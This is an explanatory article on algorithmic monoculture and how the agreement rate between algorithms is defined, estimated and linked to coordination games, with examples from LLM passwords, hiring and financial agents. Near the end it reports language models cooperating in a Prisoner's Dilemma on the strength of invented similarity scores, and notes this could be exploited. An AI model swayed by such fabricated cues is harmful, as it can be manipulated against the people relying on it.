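# Algorithmic monoculture and the agreement rate: how shared algorithms lead to the same outcomes

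## What is algorithmic monoculture?

Algorithmic monoculture is the state in which many people or firms make decisions with the same algorithm, or with algorithms so similar that their decisions coincide. For example, two strangers who each ask a chat assistant for a password may end up using the same one. Early in 2026 the security company Irregular, in *Vibe Password Generation*, sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to Claude Opus 4.6 fifty times, each time in a new conversation. The fifty answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character string appeared 18 times. Strength calculators had rated a password from the same model as excellent, at around 100 bits of entropy, which would take centuries to guess. But these calculators assess each password in isolation, and much of the weakness comes from how many other people have the same one.

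Both strangers here used the same model, but more often the algorithms differ somewhat. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and computer scientist at Northeastern University, described both situations in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*). In the strong form of monoculture, one algorithm dominates a sector. In the "weaker but more typical form", developers build algorithms in similar ways from similar data, so the algorithms make similar decisions.

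In *When every AI model gives the same advice*, Neely (2026) describes an informal experiment that illustrates the weaker form. Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. When asked which book will change your life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Telling them to avoid the obvious answer mostly led them to the same second choice. Collier included no personal context with the questions, so people whose assistants have personal information about them may well get more varied answers.

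The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms. Real markets usually lie somewhere between the two. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the hiring vendor pymetrics, which used 42 of its models at more than one company each. For other jobs, pymetrics built separate models using the same method.

### From crops to hiring

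The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where it means planting a single crop. A disease that kills one plant can kill the whole field, while some plants usually survive in a mixed planting. Computer security researchers applied the same argument to networks in which every machine runs the same software and so has the same flaws. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) argued that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse.

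A few years later, the US Air Force planned to put virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers, which alarmed some security experts. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University reported on a workshop held in October 2007 to examine the plan. Their report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit. Some attacks exploit machines that administrators configured badly. Giving every machine a single configuration, locked down by experts, protects against these attacks, which the workshop participants thought were probably the most common at the time. Other attacks exploit bugs in the software itself. Uniformity makes these worse because every machine has the same bug. A third kind exploits misplaced trust between machines, which uniform software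 does not fix.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add artificial diversity by randomly changing how each copy of a program lays out its memory. These changes break many attacks without affecting the program's normal behaviour. Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that the usual warning about software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads".

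The crop comparison has another weakness. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) points out that South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, whereas an organisation that diversifies its computers can perhaps manage two operating systems. The organisation then bears much of the cost of diversity but gets little of the protection. An employer who replaces one screening vendor with two may have the same problem, especially if both vendors trained their systems on similar data.

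Early concerns about monoculture were about rare shocks, such as a virus or a plant disease. In lending, the worry was that a shared credit model might work well for years and then fail everywhere at once when the economy turned. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that, even without a shock, two firms can both do worse by adopting a shared ranking of candidates that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. This result started most of the current research. Critics of monoculture no longer need to forecast a disaster, but they do need to compare its outcomes with what independent decisions would have achieved.

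Raghavan has since become one of the researchers more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against judging algorithms by "a quick analogy with agriculture" and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. They also suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because every decision traces back to one algorithm.

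### Components, outputs and outcomes

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Kleinberg and Raghavan used "monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to include systems built in similar ways. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, describe a literature that applies it to models whose answers agree strikingly often, whatever the reason. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, told Smith that she applies it whenever "similar outcomes occur because of algorithms", including a simple rule that applicants need a college degree.

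These definitions pick out different things, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Shared components** are a cause: the same model, the same training data, the same vendor.
- **Matching outputs** are what the algorithms return. The agreement rate measures them, as the probability that independent draws from two algorithms, each with its given input, produce the same action.
- **Matching outcomes** are what finally happens to people, for example that one applicant hears "no" from every employer. They are a possible effect.

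Algorithms that share components can still produce different outputs. The fifty password requests all went to one model, which produced 30 different strings. Matching outputs also do not prove that algorithms share components, because competent algorithms will agree on a question's correct answer however different their origins. In an October 2026 test by Mikah Sargent, described in TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), ChatGPT named Canberra as the capital of Australia in all five new chats, which is the same answer found in an atlas.

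In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested the "component-sharing hypothesis", which is that if deployed systems share components, more people will get bad outcomes from all of them. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results that depended heavily on how the developers adapted it. Outcomes can also match without an algorithm. Long before screening software existed, hiring managers at different companies often agreed about applicants because their companies needed similar people or the managers held the same prejudices.

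Identical outputs can also fail to produce identical outcomes, as a simple example from Hedden and Raghavan shows. Two firms with one job each use the same ranking of three candidates, A above B above C. The firm that moves first hires A and rejects B. The other firm then hires B, because A is no longer available. B therefore gets different outcomes from the two firms, even though their rankings agree completely. C gets no job, but with three candidates and two jobs, someone would be left without one under any pair of rankings.

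That argument depends on a fixed number of jobs and on firms that work down a list. If each employer instead rejects everyone below a cut-off score before a human reads anything, a single low score prevents an applicant from reaching a human reader at any of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that what matters is who gets hired in the end, and that an unsuccessful applicant gains little from having passed the first screen. This is a fair point about total employment, but it is less reassuring for an applicant whose low score was a mistake, because applying elsewhere does not correct it.

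Outputs and outcomes can also diverge over time in a market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market where language models choose for shippers, and where prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. On the first day, the models' choices were as concentrated as earlier work would predict. How long the concentration lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part.

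### Algorithms, inputs and chance

Measuring agreement requires a definition of an algorithm that covers both hiring scores and chatbots. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithm very generally, as a map from inputs to probabilities over actions. Given the input "name a side of a coin", an algorithm might assign 90 per cent to heads and 10 per cent to tails, with a new draw each time it is used. A deterministic algorithm, such as the rule "reject anyone without a degree", puts all the probability on one action, so it always returns the same action for the same input. A random algorithm spreads its probability over several actions, so two people who give it the same input may get different answers.

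The odds depend on the input as well as the algorithm, so we compare algorithm-input pairs. Small changes to the input can matter a good deal. Irregular found that Claude Code, a programming agent running on the same Opus 4.6, typically called a proper random-number tool when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up itself when asked to "suggest" one.

In normal use, a language model is a randomized algorithm. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The input is the prompt, which includes the user's question and any accompanying instructions or earlier conversation.

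Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly a model favours the likeliest tokens. A low temperature makes the model nearly deterministic, while a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Irregular's fifty requests ran at a temperature of 0.7, a common choice. At 1.0, the highest that Claude allowed, the most common password still came up twice in ten tries. Raising the temperature evens out the model's existing odds, but these were very uneven to begin with.

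Two decisions are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, and they are positively correlated if one refusal makes another more likely. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If all five run the same deterministic algorithm on the same application form, all five refuse the applicant once in ten cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, similarly describe what look like several tries at an opportunity as closer to a single try.

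Two fresh conversations with one model, given the same prompt, are independent draws, because neither answer affects the other. They still often agree, because both answers come from the same probability distribution. Across many different prompts, the two sets of answers will look strongly correlated. Whether two algorithms count as independent therefore depends on what the analyst holds fixed, such as the prompt. Jo and colleagues argue that a claim of excessive agreement is meaningless until the analyst has specified what independent behaviour would look like.

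### When agreement pays and when it costs

People sometimes want to agree. Two friends who lose each other in Paris without working phones need to pick the same meeting place, and the Eiffel Tower is a good guess because each can expect the other to think of it. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which both players receive a reward only if they choose the same action.

Choosing passwords has the reverse structure. So does choosing between two roads home when both drivers would like to avoid a jam. In a coordinated divergence game, both players receive the reward only if their actions differ. The players are not rivals in either game, since they win or lose together. With a coin as the set of choices, the payoffs are these:

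| What the two players choose | Coordination game | Coordinated divergence game |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 each | 0 each |
| Both tails | 1 each | 0 each |
| One heads, one tails | 0 each | 1 each |

People do well at the coordination version, mostly by saying heads. In the divergence version, the players would be happy with either split, but they cannot talk, and their identical instructions give them no way to decide who takes heads and who takes tails. Careful reasoning does not help much if both reason alike. They will succeed half the time if each flips a real coin, and they may also succeed if they happen to be different sorts of people who make different choices. Choosing at random works better when there are more options. Two players who each pick one of the 26 letters at random will differ 25 times in 26.

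Ballestero and colleagues turned these games into prompts. One version asks for the name of any city in the world. A second adds that another language model is choosing at the same time and that a reward comes only if the names match. A third offers the reward only if the names differ. The first version measures what they call primary monoculture, the similarity of actions when nothing rewards or punishes similarity. Strategic monoculture is the rise or fall in similarity when incentives are added.

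## How is the agreement rate defined and calculated?

Comparing the three versions of the city question requires a number for how similar the answers are. Ballestero and colleagues calculate the agreement rate, the chance that two independent draws match, for any two algorithm-input pairs, (A, m) and (A′, m′), where A and A′ are the algorithms and m and m′ the inputs. Write p₁ for the probability that A, given m, chooses the first action on a list of n actions. Write q₁ for the probability that A′, given m′, chooses that same action, and so on down the list. Then:

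agreement rate = A(m) · A′(m′) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Mathematicians call a sum of this form an inner product, or dot product. As an example, suppose that two travel assistants, X and Y, each recommend one of three cities with these probabilities:

| | Paris | Tokyo | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Assistant Y | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both at once | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

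Each number in the bottom row is the product of the two above it. These products add up to 0.19, so a user of X and a user of Y get the same city about one time in five.

The self-agreement rate is the probability that an algorithm-input pair and an independent copy of it produce the same outcome. Two users of X get the same city with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, and two users of Y with probability 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.46.

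Multiplying the probabilities is correct only because the draws are independent. If X's provider saved one answer and sent it to both users, they would agree every time, even though each user's odds would still be 70/20/10.

The same formula applies when two people give one assistant different prompts. Their agreement rate is A(m) · A(m′), which can be close to zero even if the assistant nearly always gives the same answer when it receives either prompt twice.

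### Basic properties

The agreement rate runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the two algorithms have no possible action in common, and 1 only when both always choose the same action.

Two copies of an algorithm always have some chance of choosing the same action. With n possible actions, the self-agreement rate is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if the algorithm chooses every action with the same probability. The proof takes the difference between each action's probability and 1/n, squares these differences and adds them up. Because the probabilities add up to 1, this sum equals the self-agreement rate minus 1/n. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the rate cannot be less than 1/n, and it equals 1/n only if every difference is zero.

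The self-agreement rate has a maximum of 1, which it reaches only when the algorithm is deterministic, at least for that input. Squaring a probability makes it smaller unless it is 0 or 1, so the squares add up to less than 1 unless one action has all the probability.

The minimum agreement rate depends on the number of possible answers. Two copies of a model that name a month must agree at least 1/12 of the time (about 8%), and two copies that name a letter of the alphabet must agree at least 1/26 of the time (about 4%). For cities, with thousands to choose from, the minimum is close to zero. A rate of 10% is therefore near the minimum for months but far above it for cities.

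Squaring also gives most of the weight to the common answers. If an algorithm's most likely answer has a probability of 0.5, that answer contributes 0.25 to the self-agreement rate. If the other 0.5 is spread evenly over fifty rare answers, together they add only 0.005. The rate always lies between the square of the most likely answer's probability and that probability itself.

Some people find the reciprocal, 1 divided by the self-agreement rate, easier to understand. It is the number of equally likely answers that would produce the same rate. Assistant X recommends three cities, but its self-agreement rate is 0.54, so its answers are about as varied as an even choice among 1.85 cities.

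A further property connects the three rates in the example. The squared distance between two distributions is the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. Multiplying out the squares gives:

squared distance = X's self-agreement + Y's self-agreement − 2 × agreement between X and Y

For the two assistants, the differences are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.62. The right-hand side is also 0.54 + 0.46 − 0.38 = 0.62.

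Since a squared distance cannot be negative, two algorithms cannot agree with each other more often than the average of their two self-agreement rates. Ballestero and colleagues report that agreement falls when they pair different language models instead of copies of the same one. Sampling error aside, this limit means average agreement could not have risen, so only the size of the fall is informative.

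The limit applies to the average of the two algorithms' self-agreement rates, so an algorithm can agree with another more often than with a copy of itself. An assistant that always recommends Paris would agree with X 70% of the time, while a copy of X would agree with X only 54% of the time. The two self-agreement rates are 100% and 54%, and their average, 77%, is above 70%.

A low agreement rate does not show that two algorithms differ, either. Two programs that each pick a letter uniformly at random have identical distributions but agree only one time in 26. The evidence that X and Y differ is that 0.19 is well below both 0.54 and 0.46.

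### Estimating the rate from a sample

Researchers usually cannot look up the probability that a language model will answer "Paris", so they estimate it by asking the question many times and counting how often the model gives that answer. Ballestero and colleagues asked each model each version of their twelve questions fifty times, with no memory carried over between requests.

The empirical agreement rate is the share of all possible pairs of answers that match. To compare two groups, let a and b be the number of times a particular answer occurs in each, and let N and M be the total numbers of answers. Then add up the following over all the different answers:

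(a / N) × (b / M)

To measure agreement within one group, where a particular answer occurs a times out of N, add up this instead:

(a / N) × (a − 1) / (N − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both N and a because the answers are drawn without replacement. After the first draw, N − 1 answers are left, and a − 1 of them match the first. Without the subtraction, the calculation would sometimes pair an answer with itself, which always counts as a match.

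Suppose a model answers Paris 30 times, Tokyo 15 times and Rome 5 times. These 50 answers form 1,225 pairs. Of these, 435 are Paris with Paris, 105 are Tokyo with Tokyo and 10 are Rome with Rome. That makes 550 matching pairs, so the agreement rate is 550/1,225, or about 0.449. Adding the squares of the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.46, which is slightly too high.

The correction matters more when agreement is rare. If all fifty answers were different, the uncorrected rate would be 0.02 and the corrected rate would be 0. In the experiment, the human subjects matched only about 4% of the time when matching cost them a bonus. That group had about a hundred people, so leaving out the correction would have raised the rate to about 5%.

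Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, showed that the corrected formula is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true rate. He called this "almost obvious", since the formula divides the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs.

For the fifty passwords from Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives an agreement rate of about 13%, so roughly one pair of users in eight would share a password. Matches of the most common password alone make up 12.5% of all pairs. The number of different passwords doesn't show this, and counts of different answers can even rank models in the wrong order. When Ballestero and colleagues offered a reward for differing, OpenAI's o4-mini gave more different answers per question than DeepSeek-R1 (23.6 against 19), but its agreement rate was also higher (14% against 11%) because it repeated its most common answers more often.

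Fifty answers give only a rough estimate for a single question. Simpson worked out the variance of the estimate, and for a large sample it is approximately:

(4 / N) × [sum of p³ − (sum of p²)²]

If a model's true probabilities for three possible answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agreement rate estimated from fifty responses has a standard error of about 0.05. One batch of responses could easily give a rate of 0.41 and the next 0.51. Averaging over twelve similar questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.015.

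The 1,225 pairs all come from the same fifty answers, so they are not independent. Each answer belongs to 49 pairs, and a single unusual answer affects 49 comparisons. Ballestero and colleagues had registered a plan to use Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. They then noticed that it ignores the correlation between pairs and would exaggerate the significance of their results, so they switched to a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For the human subjects, they resampled whole people, each with all of their answers, in case one person's answers were related. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times and left out any pair that paired an original answer with itself.

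When the inputs vary, an analyst has to calculate the agreement rate for each applicant, or each question, and then take the average. If two lenders each approve half of all applicants, pooling all the decisions first gives an agreement rate of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. But the lenders agree on every applicant if they follow the same fixed rule and on none if they follow opposite rules, even though the overall approval rates are the same in both cases.

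### Markets and larger groups

So far each user's algorithm has been known. In a market, we may instead want the chance that two people picked at random get the same answer. Suppose that 60% of people use Assistant X and 40% use Assistant Y. Both people use X with probability 0.36, both use Y with probability 0.16, and they use different assistants with probability 0.48. The agreement rate for the market is:

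0.36 × 0.54 + 0.16 × 0.46 + 0.48 × 0.19 ≈ 0.36

A shorter method is to average the two distributions, weighted by market share. The average gives Paris a probability of 0.46, Tokyo 0.24 and Rome 0.30, and the squares of these probabilities also add up to about 0.36. The method works for any number of algorithms, and for people who use a single model with different prompts if each prompt is weighted by how common it is.

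In this market, people agree less often than they would if everyone used X (0.54) or everyone used Y (0.46). The rate is lowest, at 0.34, when about 44% of people use X. But adding a second algorithm can also increase agreement. Suppose that everyone picks one of ten cities, including Paris, uniformly at random, so that two people agree 10% of the time. If half of them switch to an assistant that always recommends Paris, the rate rises to 32.5%.

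For some purposes, it matters whether a whole group gets the same answer. The probability that k independent draws from one distribution are all the same is:

p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ

With k = 2, this is the self-agreement rate. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. All runs agree 82% of the time with two runs, 73% with three, and 43% with eight. The system is equally consistent in each case, but more runs give more chances for a mismatch.

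It is hard to compare the consistency of systems that researchers ran different numbers of times, because each extra run is another chance for a system to change its decision. Khatchadourian studied financial agents, which are language models that investigate a case by calling software tools. In a task about suspicious transactions, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same recorded decision every time on 82% of cases, and GPT-OSS 20B did so on 86%. But Sonnet had only three runs per case, while GPT-OSS had eight, so the difference in consistency is probably larger than four points.

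Studies also use a simpler measure, the share of runs that match one chosen reference run. Khatchadourian warns that the result depends on how the researcher chooses the reference. In the sample of 30 Paris, 15 Tokyo and 5 Rome answers, a Paris reference matches 29 of the other 49, or 59%. If the reference is chosen at random instead, the expected share is 45%, the same as the agreement rate.

When a group contains different algorithms, the agreement rates for pairs do not determine how often the whole group agrees. Suppose one assistant recommends Paris or Tokyo with equal odds, another Tokyo or Rome, and a third Rome or Paris. Any two of them agree 25% of the time, but all three can never agree. If each assistant instead recommends Paris half the time and otherwise names a city that neither of the others ever recommends, any two still agree 25% of the time, but all three agree 12.5% of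 the time. A researcher who wants to know how often every employer turns down the same applicant therefore has to measure that directly.

### The same measure in other fields

The empirical agreement rate comes from *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), an experimental study of how people coordinate. Mehta and colleagues called it the coordination index. Ballestero and colleagues renamed it because the old name makes little sense in a game where players try to differ.

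The sum of squares itself is much older, and researchers in several fields came up with it for different purposes. In 1922 the American codebreaker William Friedman introduced the index of coincidence, which in its basic form is the probability that two letters drawn at random from a text are the same. It is about 6.7% for English, compared with 3.8% if all 26 letters were equally common. A cipher that replaces each letter with its own fixed substitute does not change the index, because it only renames the letters. Codebreakers can therefore recognise such a cipher before they can read the message. Likewise, renaming the actions in the same way for both algorithms does not change the agreement rate.

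Simpson measured how concentrated a population is by the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same group, such as a species. He noted that the statistician Udny Yule had already used almost the same formula in a 1944 book on literary vocabulary. Yule's version divided by N² instead of N(N − 1) and multiplied by 1,000. Ecologists now call the measure Simpson's index. Because a high value means low diversity, they often report its reciprocal or subtract it from 1.

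Ecologists also compare two places using Morisita's overlap index, from 1959, which in effect divides the agreement rate between two samples by the average of their self-agreement rates. Two identical distributions score 1, even if they are uniform and samples from them rarely match. Assistants X and Y score 0.19 / 0.5 = 0.38. The index is better than the agreement rate for judging whether two algorithms behave alike, but worse for predicting whether their users will end up with the same outcome.

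Economists call the sum the Herfindahl index, after Orris Herfindahl, who used it in a 1950 dissertation on the steel industry. Competition authorities assess mergers with it, adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. For a market split 60/40, the index is 0.52, which is the probability that two random customers have the same supplier.

The Herfindahl index of a market for algorithms equals the agreement rate among its users if every algorithm is deterministic and no two ever choose the same action. In the example of X and Y, the index is 0.52 but people agree only 36% of the time, because both assistants vary their answers. If the algorithms are deterministic but sometimes choose the same action, the agreement rate is higher than the index. For example, ten vendors with equal shares have an index of 0.1, but their customers would always agree if all ten algorithms gave the same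 answer.

### Deciding which answers match

The definition takes the list of possible actions as given, but in practice someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose a model answers "New York" 20% of the time and "New York City" 20% of the time. Together, these contribute 0.08 to the self-agreement rate if they are counted as separate answers and 0.16 if they are counted as one. Merging answers can increase the rate but never lower it.

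Ballestero and colleagues removed accents and capital letters, corrected spelling mistakes by hand, and then had GPT-5 combine plurals, acronyms and alternative names. They counted "blue" and "sky blue" as different answers. When the models simply had to name a colour, 78% of their answers were "blue" and 2% were "sky blue". Counting them as one would have raised the agreement rate among the pooled answers by about three percentage points. The team standardised the human and model answers separately, so any difference in strictness would affect the comparison between them.

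Calculating the agreement rate also requires a rule for unreadable replies. About 4% of the models' replies did not follow the requested format. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, interpreted these where it could, and the team excluded the rest, about 2% of all replies. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software instead used a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one in the reply, so two unreadable replies to the same case would count as agreement. The records do not show how often this happened.

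When behaviour is more complicated, researchers have to choose what to compare. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle problems in financial data, running each case three times. All three runs recorded the same decision on 84% of cases, used the same set of tools on 56%, and used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. The last figure can never be higher than the second, because runs that use the same tools in the same order also use the same set of tools. But runs that use the same tools can still reach different decisions. In the task about suspicious transactions, GPT-OSS repeated its sequence of tools on 92% of cases and its decision on only 86%.

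One of Sonnet's cases involved a trade with a negative price. All three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, also the software's default, but only one run called the tool that refers a problem to a human. The three runs agreed if a bank cares only about the final decision, but not if it relies on staff hearing about such trades.

The agreement rate also doesn't measure how far apart two different decisions are. If only identical numbers count as a match, lenders that offer interest rates of 5.00% and 5.01% disagree just as much as lenders that offer 5% and 25%. For numerical decisions, a researcher has to choose how close two numbers must be to count as a match, and a wider range gives a higher agreement rate.

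### Correctness and cause

The agreement rate measures how often decisions match, not how often they are right. If two lenders decide independently and each approves a creditworthy applicant 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time, almost always on the right decision. If each instead refuses such an applicant 90% of the time, they still agree 82% of the time, but almost always on the wrong decision. The rate is the same because swapping "approve" and "refuse" only renames the actions. Measuring accuracy requires a separate record of which decisions were right.

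Shared training data, a leading question and a single correct answer can all produce the same agreement rate, so the rate alone does not identify the cause. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one of these factors and holds the others constant.

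## Why do users of the same deterministic algorithm act identically?

A deterministic algorithm always returns the same action for a given input, so two people who use it with the same input always act identically. Whether this helps or hurts them depends on the game they are playing.

Ballestero and colleagues connect the agreement rate to the players' rewards in a short result, Proposition 4. In a coordination game, the expected payoff, which is the average over many rounds, is:

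1 × (probability of a match) + 0 × (probability of a difference) = agreement rate

A coordinated divergence game swaps the rewards, so the expected payoff is 1 minus the agreement rate. The travel assistants X and Y had an agreement rate of 0.19, so a user of X and a user of Y would average a payoff of 0.19 if they needed to end up in the same city and 0.81 if they needed to avoid each other. Two users of X, who agree more often, would average 0.54 and 0.46.

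Corollary 1 applies this result to two users who run the same algorithm on the same input without randomness. Their agreement rate is 1, so by Proposition 4 each user receives the best possible payoff, 1, in the coordination game and the worst possible payoff, 0, in the divergence game.

A more accurate algorithm does not stop its users from making the same choice. A navigation app that correctly finds the emptier of two roads still sends both drivers down it.

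The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for perfect agreement. For example, two unrelated programs that always recommend Paris also agree every time, whatever their users type.

### What random choice guarantees

Suppose the two players choose from the same five actions, which gives 25 combinations. The actions match in 5 of them and differ in the other 20, so the divergence game has four times as many winning combinations as the game that rewards matching. Each winning combination is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone.

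Ballestero and colleagues first consider players who ignore the names of the actions. They call a strategy neutral if renaming the actions does not change it. Swapping the names of two actions with different probabilities would change the strategy, so a neutral strategy must choose each of the five actions with probability 0.2. Uniform random choice by both players is therefore the only neutral way to play either game (Proposition 1). It is also a Nash equilibrium, because every action has the same chance of matching an opponent who chooses uniformly.

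Propositions 2 and 3 give the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. A player who chooses uniformly at random from the five actions matches the other player's action with probability 0.2, whatever that action is. This guarantees an expected payoff of 0.2 in the coordination game and 0.8 in the divergence game. No strategy can guarantee more, because the opponent might also choose uniformly, and then every action has a 0.2 chance of a match. With n actions, the guarantees are 1/n and (n − 1)/n.

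| Players, with five actions | Coordination payoff | Divergence payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Same deterministic algorithm, same input | 1 | 0 |
| At least one player chooses uniformly at random | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Two deterministic algorithms that choose different actions | 0 | 1 |

In the divergence game, either player can secure 0.8 for both by randomising alone. Two copies of one algorithm with the same input cannot do better than 0.8 if they draw independently, because their self-agreement rate is at least 1/5. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them.

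### Changing one condition at a time

Users of the same deterministic algorithm can all get different results if their inputs differ. For example, a clinic with ten appointment slots, numbered 0 to 9, could use a program that gives each patient the slot matching the last digit of their ID number. Ten patients with consecutive IDs would then all get different slots. If they picked slots at random, this would happen only about once in 2,800 attempts.

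If the clinic issues ID numbers at random, two patients get the same slot one time in ten, just as if the program had chosen at random. But different inputs can produce different outcomes only if the algorithm uses the part that differs. A program that used the first digit would put everyone in slot 4 if every ID began with a 4.

The agreement rate therefore depends on the inputs as well as the algorithm. For the clinic's program, it is 0 for IDs 113 and 117 but 1 for IDs 113 and 223. This matters in hiring, where an applicant may send the same CV to ten employers. If all ten use the same deterministic scoring program with the same settings, the CV gets the same score each time, although the employers may still make different decisions about the applicant.

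It is harder to tell whether two inputs to a chatbot are the same. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the input can include retrieved documents and software tool results as well as the visible conversation. One of its examples is a customer support agent that handles a refund dispute using the customer's account history and the company's refund policy. Two customers who type the same complaint probably give this agent different inputs. The agent may still give them the same answer if its decision doesn't depend on the details that differ.

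Different algorithms can still produce the same action. If both are deterministic, their agreement rate is either 0 or 1 for any one pair of inputs. Averaged over many loan applicants, it is the share who get the same decision from both. Suppose one lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600 and another requires 620. If 5% of applicants score between these cut-offs, the lenders agree on the other 95%, even if they developed their systems separately.

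Randomness lowers the self-agreement rate, but a small amount does not lower it much. Consider an algorithm that picks its favourite of five actions with probability 1 − e and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Its self-agreement rate is:

(1 − e)² + e²/4

The agreement rate is 0.81 when e = 0.1, so two users in a divergence game would still lose about four times out of five. The rate falls to 0.31 at e = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.2 at e = 0.8, when all five actions are equally likely.

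The users' draws also have to be independent. Software normally gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a random-looking sequence. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the model, its input and the computing environment fully determines the model's sampled answer. Two users who share all four would get the same "random" answer. We can also treat the seed as part of the input, so that independent seeds separate users as different ID numbers do at the clinic.

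### Identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Symmetry also limits what copies can do in games that reward more than matching or differing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff with typical numbers:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But each player gets only 1 if both defect, compared with 2 if both cooperate. Two copies of a deterministic player with identical prompts must either both cooperate or both defect, so neither can exploit the other.

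Symmetry does not determine which of these two outcomes occurs. For example, two copies of a program that always defects will get 1 each. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a player should cooperate because it faces a copy. According to causal decision theory, players should consider only what their choice causes. Since one player's choice does not cause the other's, both should defect. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what a choice indicates. Cooperating is very strong evidence that a copy will cooperate too, so under this theory both should cooperate.

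Two evidential reasoners do better than two causal ones, receiving a payoff of 2 each instead of 1. A causal decision theorist can reply that each defector got one more than it would have got by cooperating, given what the other player did. This is correct, but the comparison involves an outcome that exact copies can never reach, in which one cooperates and the other defects.

Most real players are similar without being exact copies. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describe similarity with a number b. This is the probability, from one player's point of view, that the other will make the same change of strategy. Suppose both players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. With the payoffs above, it expects:

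b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than the 2 it gets from cooperating if b is above one half. Starting from mutual defection, a player that switches to cooperation gets 2b on average, which is more than the 1 it gets if both keep defecting, again if b is above one half. So players who reason this way end up cooperating if they are similar enough.

When b is 0, the theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must choose the shared strategy with the highest payoff. In the divergence game, that strategy is to choose uniformly at random. The theory assumes some evidential reasoning, so it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Kundu and colleagues intended it mainly as a description of how language models behave.

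Nine models were each given a similarity score between 0% and 100% before playing. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change happened by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores.

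In the later experiments, Kundu and colleagues usually calculated similarity scores as the agreement rate on a set of test questions. But two models that agree on personality questions may act differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the input is different. The models mostly did not account for this. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude responded to high scores even when the scores supposedly came from random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated such scores as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Someone could therefore exploit a model by inventing a high score to get it to cooperate.

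Acting identically is a disadvantage in games where the best outcome requires the players to act differently. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If both use the same deterministic algorithm, they either both swerve or both drive straight and crash.

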